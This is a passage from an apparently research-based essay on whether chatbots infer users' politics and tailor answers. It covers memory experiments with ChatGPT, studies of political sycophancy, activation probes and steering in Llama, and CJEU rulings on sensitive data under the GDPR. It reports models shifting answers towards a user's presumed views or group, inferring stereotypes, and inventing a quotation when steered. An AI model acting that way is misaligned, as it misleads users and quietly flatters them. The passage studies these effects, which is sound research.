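Garimella suggests testing whether a remembered political concern changes ChatGPT's answers by giving it different remembered profiles and asking the same questions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) had already tried this on a small scale with GPT-4o in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*.

The researchers invented one user with views typical of US Republican voters, one with views typical of Democratic voters, and one about whom ChatGPT knew nothing. The first two differed on gun rights, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The Republican user, for instance, prioritised gun rights over gun control and opposed DEI programmes. Neither profile named a party. The researchers supplied the views in two ways, as custom instructions and through memory, and used new accounts so that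 older chats would not interfere.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu had difficulty getting ChatGPT to save the views to memory. They first typed the statements five times, then another five, but ChatGPT saved nothing. They then discussed the issues with it, giving reasons and answering its follow-up questions. After eight messages about abortion, ChatGPT saved a long note beginning "Strongly supports abortion rights". Immediately afterwards, it saved the Democratic user's support for DEI programmes from a single sentence, and did the same with gun control.

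ChatGPT saved the Republican user's views less readily. It saved nothing from eleven messages in favour of gun rights, but after it had saved a note on abortion, one sentence about guns was enough. It responded to twenty messages against DEI programmes and ten expressing concern about vaccination with counterarguments but saved no memory, and the researchers finally had to write "Remember that I oppose DEI programs" and a similar instruction for vaccination. ChatGPT may have been more willing to save left-leaning views, but the difference could also be due to chance or the order of topics, since there was only one account per side and the conversations differed. The test does show that ChatGPT could save a plainly political opinion without being asked, while OpenAI was saying publicly that it steered the system away from proactively remembering sensitive information.

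The researchers then asked each user's ChatGPT eight questions in separate chats. Two were about news and scientific developments from March 2025. The other six were about how to improve America, the world's biggest problems, how to improve the world, the effects of climate change, the role of immigration in a country's identity, and whether America needs voter registration. None covered the four issues in the profiles.

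ChatGPT's selection of news showed no political pattern, and all versions described the effects of climate change in much the same way. Answers differed most clearly on open questions about problems and remedies. When users with custom instructions asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers where needed and favouring immigrants selected on merit to the Republican user, and automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic user. For improving the whole world, it suggested church programmes and border enforcement to the Republican user, and girls' education and renewable energy to the Democratic user. The contrast was milder with memory instead of custom instructions. ChatGPT ranked climate change and environmental damage first among the world's problems for the Democratic user and third for the Republican user.

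The border barriers are the most telling detail because immigration wasn't one of the four issues. The model had to infer a view on immigration from views on gun rights, abortion, DEI and vaccination, relying on how these views tend to go together in American politics. This is implicit personalization, a change in the answers caused by something the model inferred about the user. The inference would have been wrong for an opponent of abortion who favours open borders.

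Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words found in both texts divided by the number found in either, so identical vocabularies score 1. On average, the answers to the unknown user scored 0.32 and 0.31 against the two Democratic versions, and 0.26 and 0.25 against the two Republican ones. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default. But changing how ChatGPT received the Republican user's views made as much difference to its vocabulary as reversing them. The Republican user's answers with memory scored 0.23 against the same user's answers with custom instructions, and 0.24 against the Democratic user's answers with memory.

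The researchers didn't measure how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Each version answered each question once, except for the two questions about March 2025, which the researchers asked on two different days. The same user mostly got different news on those two days. The study is too small to show how often a remembered opinion affects unrelated answers, or whether vocabulary such as "local" for one side and "global" for the other would persist over a hundred repetitions, though it can show that such effects sometimes occur and what they look like.

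### Telling the model who the user is, or what the user thinks

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on 13 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini. Political sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its political answers towards the user's stated or apparent views. The experiment tested whether models that shift towards stated views also tend to shift towards apparent ones.

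The study used 450 policy questions on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, stricter air-quality standards are followed by 22% more new investment in renewable energy and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers. The model under test had to comment on the item in at most 200 words, under four conditions. The prompt contained the item alone, or added a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from someone whose group was not stated, or both the description and an opinion.

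The groups came from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology, which sorts Americans into nine types, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The study measured the shift, which is the score with the added information minus the score for the item alone.

A group description moved all 13 models towards that group's side, though the user had expressed no view on the question. The effect varied widely. The gap between a model's rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points on the 20-point scale for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 4.6 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 4.0 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

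The order was nearly reversed when users stated their opinions. Llama's gap was 10.3 and Mistral's 8.3, whereas Kimi's was −5.2, meaning that it moved away from whatever the user had argued. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 would be an exact reversal. Thirteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they are enough to show that a model can be susceptible to one kind of influence but not the other. Testing Kimi only with stated opinions would therefore wrongly suggest that it doesn't flatter its users.

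When a model was given both the group and an opinion, either one added little to the shift caused by the other. The average combined shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the sum of the two separate shifts was between 6.6 and 10.5 points.

The judging models also marked answers that treated one position as the only defensible one, or that left out one side's facts.

| What the model knew about the user | One position treated as the only defensible one | One side's facts left out |
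|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Stated opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Answers tailored to a group were thus less openly one-sided than those tailored to a stated opinion, although their political position had clearly shifted. This makes the tailoring harder to notice for a reader who sees only one answer.

Fu and colleagues also report that group membership can override what a user argues. When a user from the "Committed Conservatives" put forward a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. This result deserves some suspicion because of how the test opinions were written. When a prompt included both a group and an opinion, GPT-4.1 had written the opinion in the group's voice, even if the group would normally reject it, and some of these attempts failed. One published example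 is supposed to be a right-leaning argument on parental leave by a member of the "Outsider Left", but it ends by calling for paid leave as a right. If the conservatives' left-leaning opinions similarly ended up supporting the right-leaning side, the models may have been following the opinion rather than the group. The opinions written without a group don't seem to have this problem, since human readers identified the intended side in all ten they checked.

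The scores are approximate. On 100 answers from the condition with both pieces of information, the judging models' average scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, which is high enough to trust the general direction of the scores but not small differences between models.

The researchers also gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. This changed the models' starting positions, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user could shift those positions. The researchers didn't test a plain instruction to ignore the user's politics, which would be a more natural safeguard.

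### Why adapting to an inferred opinion is a separate finding

Suppose Lena writes that fuel taxes should rise, and the chatbot agrees a little too readily. She knows what she told it, so she can open a new chat, claim the opposite and see whether it agrees again. Some of the adaptation may be reasonable, because a good answer would respond to her argument.

Now suppose she only asks whether fuel taxes should rise, and the chatbot leaves out what they cost rural commuters because it has stored a memory about the cargo bike. The answer seems sensible to her, and she has no reason to think that her neighbour, who once asked about diesel pick-ups, would have got a different one. The chatbot may also be wrong about her views, and she can't correct the mistake unless she finds out about it. Even a stated opinion can be insincere or badly put, and inferring an opinion adds further errors, which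 are common when the evidence consists of everyday remarks.

The remedies also differ. A developer could train a model not to shift towards users' views when they state them, but the results for Kimi suggest that such a model might still tailor its answers to the user's presumed group. Keeping political profiles out of memory would not stop a model from agreeing with whatever the user has just typed.

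Neither experiment tested Lena's case, because both gave the model far more evidence of the user's politics than a mention of a cargo bike and a night train. Fu and colleagues told the models, for example, that 97% of "Faith and Flag Conservatives" are Republicans or lean that way and that the group strongly supports Donald Trump, so the models only had to guess what such a person would think about an issue such as air-quality standards. The researchers also told the models that the analysis was for a user with this background, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu left out the party but supplied opinions on four of the most partisan issues in American politics.

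There is evidence that small hints about other characteristics are enough to change a model's answers. The ballet dancers and wrestlers in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study got different career advice, and Fu and colleagues cite work by Vera Neplenbroek and others in which demographic cues led models to personalize answers by stereotype. Politics is probably not entirely different, given how well GPT-4o inferred party support from people's collected non-political comments. But a model that can infer a user's politics when a researcher asks it to doesn't necessarily do so when the user wants a recipe, and if it does, the inference may never affect an answer. Comparing answers can't settle whether the model made the inference.

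## Signs of partisanship inside a language model

To find out whether a model has inferred a user's politics, researchers have to examine its internal calculations as well as its answers. Outside researchers can't do this with ChatGPT, so they use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and record every intermediate number as the model runs.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, the small Meta model that also guessed party support from forum posts, uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each of its 32 layers updates these numbers, called activations, using information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to predict the next token. By the middle layers, the activations at the last token of a tweet can contain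 information about the whole tweet, such as its subject or tone, although no single number represents tone.

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such information. Researchers record the activations for many texts whose category they know, then fit one weight to each number. The usual kind, a logistic probe, calculates

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the text belongs to a category such as "written by a Republican".

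Suppose a model had only two activations, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. A tweet with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so p is 0.88. A tweet with activations (1, −2) scores −1, so p is 0.27.

The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations while it writes. Adding three times w to the second tweet's activations gives (2.8, 0.4), which scores 2, the same as the first tweet. Ablation instead subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the direction. This changes the second tweet's activations to (1.6, −1.2), with a score of 0 and a p of 0.5. After either change, the remaining layers continue from the altered activations. If the output changes as expected, the direction affects what the model writes.

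Researchers often report a probe's AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

### 190,491 tweets from Congress

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) applied these methods to party politics. The data were 190,491 tweets that sitting members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with its author's party. Tam ran the tweets through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a separate probe for each layer to tell Republicans from Democrats.

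In the first few layers the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed between 0.92 and 0.945 in all later layers. At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, it was 0.935 in cross-validation, which scores each tweet with a probe trained on other tweets. The paper's headline figure of 0.945 for that layer comes from a less strict calculation.

Those other tweets may have included many by the same politician. Tam doesn't report keeping each member's tweets together when dividing the data, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise individual members by their home states and favourite phrases. The Austrian study of parliamentary speeches avoided this problem by testing its classifier on members whose speeches were not in the training data.

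Tam used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the direction consists of. This second network expresses the model's activations as a combination of at most 64 features out of 32,768. Five of the ten features with the most weight matched partisan themes. The thirty tweets that activated one of them most strongly all came from Republicans and attacked the administration over subjects such as tax collection and immigration enforcement. For another feature, all thirty came from Democrats and concerned voting rights and democracy. Much of the direction therefore seems to consist of party talking points, which don't appear in Lena's questions about cargo bikes and lasagne.

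There is good evidence that a model's activations contain political information. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) examined the attention heads of three open models, the components that move information between tokens. They found political directions in which similar perspectives lie close together.

### Why the model scored only 64.4% when asked

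Tam also asked Llama directly which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it was right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy is not directly comparable to the AUC of 0.945, because the two figures measure different things. Tam, however, interprets the gap roughly as a sign that the model contains far more information about party than its answers show.

Unlike AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, accuracy also depends on the cutoff between the parties. Suppose a classifier gives three Republican tweets scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, and three Democratic tweets 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. Every Republican tweet ranks above every Democratic one, so the AUC is 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, however, the classifier labels all six tweets Republican, so its accuracy is only 50%. Llama's accuracy would fall in the same way if it assigned unclear cases to one party.

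Tam adds that many tweets say nothing about party, such as Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus". Such tweets do lower accuracy more than AUC, but they can't account for the whole gap. If Llama labelled every informative tweet correctly and guessed on the rest, an accuracy of 64.4% would mean that about 71% of tweets were uninformative. Even an ideal probe would then have an AUC of only about 0.75. (With a share q of uninformative tweets, accuracy is 1 − q/2. The AUC is 1 − q²/2, because only a pair of two uninformative tweets comes down to a coin toss.)

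Training probably matters more. Each probe learned from roughly 150,000 labelled tweets, whereas Llama answered without any examples. A probe can learn that a slogan, a place name or a habit of punctuation goes with one party even if Llama itself never links them. In that case, some of the knowledge is in the probe's weights, and the gap between the probes' results and Llama's answers doesn't measure how much information Llama contains but leaves out of its answers.

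### Pushing the model left and right

Tam next steered Llama by shifting its activations along the direction at layer 18, which leaves enough later layers for the change to take effect. The shift was between 15% and 30% of the size of the activations. The 150 test prompts covered contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action.

Pushing Llama to the left or right reversed the stance of some answers. It completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a fairer and more effective system when pushed left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. In other answers, the tone changed more than the substance. Llama described Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" in one version and as representing "the radical left" in the other.

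Llama also invented quotations. Its rightward answer on Medicare for All quoted Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, as predicting a tax increase of 20 to 30%, but Tam found no source for the statement. Readers would find such an error harder to spot than a random one because the person quoted might plausibly have said it.

Tam also published results for five prompts with no explicit political content. When asked for good places to move to, Llama suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam reports that steering did not change recommendations for a car or a home energy source, although both subjects have political associations.

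These examples show that the direction can affect the output, but not how reliably. Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts produced each kind of change, or what happened after equally large pushes in random directions. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of how models represent their users, found that random pushes alone flipped 13% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about the user, and 27% of those of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model. Some of Tam's published outputs also fit the theory badly. After a push to the right, Llama described adding justices to the Supreme Court as "a power grab by Trump", and it opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed.

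### Why removing the direction didn't make the text neutral

If Llama's partisanship lay entirely along this direction, ablation should produce neutral text. It produced a neutral biographical sentence about Bernie Sanders, and an answer on a $15 minimum wage that mentioned both higher incomes and possible job losses. But other outputs still described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy" and included a warning that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis.

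Tam suggests several explanations, which could all be true. Training may have given Llama a general political lean that is spread across its weights and that no single direction captures. Partisanship may also occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the strongest. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that analysing political opinions along a single axis can mix up different concepts. Tam also suggests that later layers may rebuild the signal from information that the ablation left in place.

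Ablation itself could also contribute. It sets w · x to zero, so the probe's estimate becomes σ(b), which equals 0.5 only if b is zero. Otherwise, the "neutral" point lies on one party's side of the probe's decision boundary.

Tam concludes that ablation weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality. Removing one such direction from a model therefore wouldn't be enough for a provider to claim that the model no longer responds to politics.

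### Whether the direction describes the user

Tam's probe classified public statements by politicians, who write to display their party loyalty. The steering prompts contained no information about who was asking, and Tam introduced the partisan slant. Tam presents the result as evidence that a model which infers a user's partisan leaning will answer to match, but the experiments included no such users.

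The direction may instead represent the kind of text that Llama is reading or writing. A model needs some representation of a Republican voice to continue a Republican speech, but it needn't apply that representation to a user who asks for a recipe. Several of Llama's steered answers support this interpretation because they resemble partisan news articles, with quotations and bylines.

Tam didn't test whether activations recorded during ordinary conversations shift with users' actual politics, or whether removing that shift makes the answers given to users on the left and right more similar. Without both tests, the study doesn't connect the direction to users or establish that Llama infers an ordinary user's politics in conversation and acts on the inference.

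### A dashboard of what the chatbot assumes

Research on other attributes has come closer to studying real users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for a "user model", an internal representation of the person in the conversation. They tested for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not politics.

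The researchers had no suitable real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 invented ones. For example, they instructed the models to make sure that a male user's conversation reflected his gender. They then appended the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained probes on the activations at that point. These probes were right for 94% to 98% of the conversations held back for testing, depending on the attribute. A second set, trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message, was right for 91% to 96% and worked better for steering.

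For each attribute, the researchers asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and steered the model towards opposite kinds of user. GPT-4 then correctly matched the answers to the users for between 93% and 100% of the questions. In one case, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. The model at first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

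Chen and colleagues used the probes to build a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed the model's apparent assumptions about the user, with a percentage for each, and let the user correct them. Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average.

That figure is less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants had a university degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

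The dashboard's mistakes are better evidence. It classified one man as female while the chatbot was recommending dresses, and Chen and colleagues saw several cases where a wrong reading matched the model's behaviour. This suggests that the probes picked up something the model was using, whether or not it was true of the person.

Some participants welcomed the dashboard, and one said that if such a model of her existed, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot inferred about them. A line for politics would create a further problem, because the provider would have to calculate an explicit political label for Lena before showing it to her.

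### Miso soup and the "no information" setting

The users in Chen and colleagues' conversations had to reflect their assigned attributes, which built stereotypes into the training data. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated the attributes from the stereotypes. They trained their probes only on introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or gave no such information, then applied the probes to conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Politics was again not among the attributes.

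Stereotyped topics shifted the probes' readings. When users hadn't mentioned their race, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian items, such as miso soup. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Even when users had stated their gender at the start, Llama's probe got it wrong in up to 38.6% of conversations with contrary stereotypes.

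When a user asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Direct questions may be an equally poor test of whether a chatbot has inferred someone's politics.

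Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the effect by steering the model. This worked well when users had stated their identity and the researchers steered towards it. When users had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information", but the stereotyped group then appeared even more often in answers to indirect questions. A cautious provider would want the "no information" setting for political opinions.

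### How far word counts get on their own

A probe can score highly because the model has inferred something about the user, or because the text contains words that reveal it. In a 2024 talk titled *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the dashboard, asked whether such probes detect "a world model or a word model". They compared the probe's reading of the user's wealth for "I have a Rolls-Royce" with its reading for a sentence in which a friend of a friend has one. A probe that reacts only to the car's name would rate both users as equally wealthy. They took the result as evidence that the language model has a model of the user.

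In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested the same concern on the dashboard study's data. For each probe, Garg calculated a floor, which is the score achievable from a simple description of the input without a language model. Here, Garg trained a linear classifier on weighted counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
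| Chen and colleagues' probes, with the added sentence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Word counts, whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Word counts, user's messages only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |

The differences between the first two rows are within the margin of error. The probes that Chen and colleagues used for steering scored slightly below the word counts on every attribute. The last row suggests that part of the signal came from the writing style of the model that generated the conversations.

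Chen and colleagues argued that their probes weren't just picking up the raw text, because accuracy rose in deeper layers. Tam similarly interprets the early layers, where probes do poorly, as containing little more than surface vocabulary. But in the first layers, the activations at the last token contain little information about the earlier words, so a probe can do badly there even if a count of all the words would do very well.

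Garg concludes that these accuracies don't show whether the language model represents its user. The conversations were meant to make the attribute visible, so the scores could be the same either way. This objection doesn't apply to all probing research. Probes trained to tell true from false statements about the size of numbers also recognised correct Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while predictions based on word counts were no better than chance. The wording had changed completely, so the probes must have relied on something the model had computed.

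Word counts also can't explain the steering results, since changing the activations changed the answers. But steering shows what happens after a researcher puts an attribute into the model, not how often the model infers one by itself. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe readings are harder to dismiss. The probes were trained only on introductions, so a word counter with the same training would have had no basis for connecting miso soup with any group, and the connection must have come from the language model.

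Tam reports no comparable word-count baseline, but one would probably score well because members of Congress repeat their party's slogans and hashtags. Conventional classifiers also came close to GPT-4o on single forum posts after training on far fewer texts. If word counts reached an AUC of 0.90 on the same tweets, most of the probe's 0.935 would not be evidence of what Llama had inferred. Using probes to check whether a provider keeps its promises would require the same comparison.

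### Political orientation in real conversations

Holmov and colleagues tested three models on real chats and on adversarial prompts from another dataset, which made up slightly more than half of the texts. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including political orientation. The political options were apolitical, centre, green, left and right. Llama 3.1 8B failed to choose one of these for 14.4% of conversations, the highest failure rate for any attribute and model. On average, all three models assumed the user was male, European, middle-income and apolitical.

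The researchers then trained probes to predict these answers from the activations at the end of the conversation, before anyone had asked about the user. The average F1 score across attributes was 0.70 for Llama, compared with 0.32 for probes trained on random numbers. Much of the information used to describe the user therefore seems to be in the activations before the question is asked. But the researchers didn't compare the probes with predictions based on word counts, and the score only measures agreement with the model's answers, which may be wrong about the user.

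They also trained probes on sentences that state an attribute directly, such as "I don't have much money", placed before an unrelated task. These probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar sentences but only 0.43, not far above chance, on the other conversations. A probe that detects "I vote Green" might therefore miss whatever happens in the model when Lena asks about the night train to Stockholm.

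Tracing a single answer back through the network could provide more direct evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes an example in which a model fills in a Wikipedia-style fact box about a user who says they like the gym and heavy weights. The paper traces which neurons, the individual units of the network, contributed to the entry "Male". The task required the model to state a gender, so the example doesn't show what the model would have done unprompted. A similar trace from a user's mention of a cargo bike to a list of climate podcasts would show the model using a political inference.

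## When data "reveal" a political opinion: the Court of Justice's rulings

Probes can't yet show how often a chatbot infers an ordinary user's politics, but this may matter less than expected under the GDPR. Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) mostly considers what someone could deduce from the data, whether or not anyone has done so.

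The CJEU established this reading in four judgments from 2022 to 2024. In each case, a national court asked how to interpret data protection law, and the CJEU answered but left the national court to decide the dispute. The CJEU did not decide in any of the four whether particular data revealed a political opinion, so applying the judgments to political opinions requires some argument.

### OT: a partner's name

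Lithuanian law required the heads of bodies that received public money to declare their private interests, and the country's Chief Ethics Commission published much of each declaration online. A declaration named the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner, and listed gifts and larger transactions. The head of one such body, known in the case only as OT, filed no declaration. In February 2018 the Commission found that he had broken the law, and he challenged the decision in court.

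The administrative court in Vilnius asked whether Article 9 allowed Lithuania's ethics commission to publish data from which readers could work out someone's political views, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The declarations had no field for sexual orientation, but readers can usually deduce it from the names of a man and his partner. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice held that publishing such data online counts as processing special-category data.

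Article 9 bans processing data "revealing" political opinions, ethnic origin or beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had observed that "revealing" fits information that someone has to deduce, while "concerning" suggests a more direct link. On that reading, the ban might not have covered a partner's name, from which sexual orientation has to be deduced. The Court refused to treat the two groups differently, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses "reveal", and partly because a narrow reading would weaken the protection the ban is meant to provide.

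The Court mentioned political opinions when it restated the question, but only sexual orientation in its formal answer. This omission would give a company only a weak argument that the ruling doesn't cover political opinions, because they belong to the "revealing" group, where the text already favours including deductions. Extending this to sexual orientation, as the Court did in OT, was the harder step.

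### Meta v Bundeskartellamt: visits to other websites

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided in February 2019 that Meta was abusing its market power. Meta collected data on what Facebook users did on other websites and apps, linked the data to their accounts and used them for purposes including personalised advertising. The German court that heard Meta's challenge asked the Court of Justice whether this was special-category processing when the sites related to a sensitive subject, and gave political parties' websites as one example.

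In July 2023, in a case involving Meta, the CJEU held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies if the data allow sensitive information about the user or anyone else to be revealed. Visiting a website may be enough, even if the user types nothing. The German court still had to check whether Meta's data "actually" allowed this.

The Court added that, because of the risk to people's fundamental rights, the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A chatbot provider therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that its guesses about users' politics are often wrong, or that it only wanted to improve its recommendations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's distinction between active and passive profiling makes little difference to whether the ban applies.

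Under the judgment, if a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban also covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. Chat transcripts look like a good example, since one message can contain both a lasagne recipe and a remark about a political party's meeting. A provider might argue that a filter could separate the two on arrival, which may work for the name of a party but is much less likely to work for harmless details that suggest a political opinion only in combination.

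Under the Court's test, a person has "manifestly made public" her data only if she intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make them accessible to the general public. Visiting a website doesn't meet that test, and clicking "Like" meets it only if the user has made an informed choice, for instance in her settings, to let an unlimited number of people see the data.

Under Article 6, processing justified by a contract must be essential to that contract, not just useful. The Court doubted that Meta needed to personalise content to fulfil its contract with users, since it could offer them an equivalent social network without personalisation. This weakens the argument that a provider has to adapt to Lena because she signed up for a personal assistant.

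### Lindenapotheke: medicines that may be for someone else

A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, including some that need no prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was processing customers' health data without valid consent. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't prevent national law from allowing competitors to bring such cases where the breach also counts as an unfair commercial practice. In a country with such a law, a chatbot provider that profiles its users' politics might face lawsuits from competitors as well as action by the authorities.

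The second issue was whether a name, an address and an order for a non-prescription medicine are health data. According to *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* by the law firm Härting, Advocate General Szpunar had pointed out that the customer may be buying the medicine for her husband, or to keep at home in case it is needed. To limit what counts as health data, he had proposed that courts look at the content of the data and all the circumstances, and ask whether they support a conclusion about the customer's health with some degree of certainty.

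The CJEU chose a wider reading. It held that such an order is health data even if the medicine is intended for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability, and not with absolute certainty". It was enough that someone could deduce an identifiable person's state of health by connecting that person with the medicine and its uses. If the medicine is for someone else who can be identified from the order, the data may concern that person's health instead. The Court repeated that neither the accuracy of the information nor the seller's purpose matters.

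Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) calls this a "probabilities test". The Court set no threshold, however, so the name overstates what the judgment contains. The Court also considered only uncertainty about who would take the medicines, since their purpose was known. In Lena's case, it is fairly clear that she is the one interested in cargo bikes, but uncertain what that interest indicates about her vote. *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran emphasises that the ruling rests on an established link between product, use and person. The CJEU has not ruled on how strong a merely statistical link has to be.

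### Schrems v Meta: what a public statement gives away

On the same day, 4 October 2024, the Court ruled on a case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems, who had never put his sexual orientation or political views on his Facebook profile. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Rantos* (2024), Schrems claimed that he still regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people. He also claimed to have received one for a female politician because an analysis had found him similar to other people who had "liked" her. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch notes that Meta's tools also collected data from the websites of political parties.

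In February 2019, Schrems mentioned at a public panel discussion in Vienna that he was gay, in order to criticise Facebook's use of such data. The organisers streamed the event and later published a recording. Austria's Supreme Court asked whether his statement allowed Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

According to the operative part of the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024), Schrems's public remark about his sexual orientation did not allow Meta to process other data about it. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his orientation public, but left that for the Austrian court to check. Even if he had, the exception for data made public would cover only the fact he had published, not data Meta had gathered through other companies' sites and apps. Otherwise, a single public remark would remove protection from all of a person's data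 on the same subject. noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, adds that he made the remark years after the processing he was complaining about.

The Court also ruled that when a company combines and analyses personal data for targeted advertising, it must limit the data by time and type. This follows from the principle of data minimisation, which covers ordinary personal data as well as sensitive data. A chatbot provider that fed every old conversation into its advertising system would therefore have a legal problem even if none of them revealed anything political.

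The Court did not rule on the politician's advertisement, because the questions before it concerned sexual orientation. This is unfortunate, since the advertisement is the closest thing in the four cases to a political inference drawn from similarity to other people.

Under the ruling, a similar limit seems to apply to the consultancy that profiles a town from public posts. If a resident has publicly posted "I vote Green", the consultancy can probably rely on that statement, but not on a guess about her politics based on her posts about bicycles.

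### A stated party, a suggestive history and a stored label

Suppose Lena tells the chatbot that she belongs to the Greens and wants help with a speech for her local branch. Her message reveals a political opinion on any reading, so the provider needs an exception under Article 9, most likely explicit consent. By sending the message, she arguably agrees to have it answered, but it is much harder to argue that she has explicitly agreed to let the provider store her membership or use it to adjust next month's answers. If she writes that her brother votes for the Christian Democrats, the ban also covers that information, and he has neither consented nor published anything.

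Mentioning a party is not always enough. A pupil who asks for a summary of every party's tax plans hasn't revealed an opinion.

Lena's actual conversation about car-sharing, vegan lasagne and night trains is the disputed case. A strict authority could argue that the conversation is capable of revealing her politics by deduction, that a probable conclusion suffices, and that the provider's intentions are irrelevant. The provider could answer that a fondness for night trains has no obvious meaning, unlike the data in the decided cases (a partner's name, a website's subject, the use of a medicine). It could also point out that the German court had to check whether Meta's data "actually" allowed sensitive information to be revealed, which would be pointless if any correlation were enough.

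The provider has the better argument when the data is a single question. GPT-4o did only modestly better than a coin toss on one non-political Reddit text, and it would be odd to say that such a text reveals the writer's vote. It did considerably better with all of a user's texts, and a year of stored conversations is closer to that. Once the service has drawn a political conclusion from those conversations, the provider can hardly argue that they cannot support one. An authority might struggle to prove that the service did so, for the same technical reasons that make probes hard to interpret.

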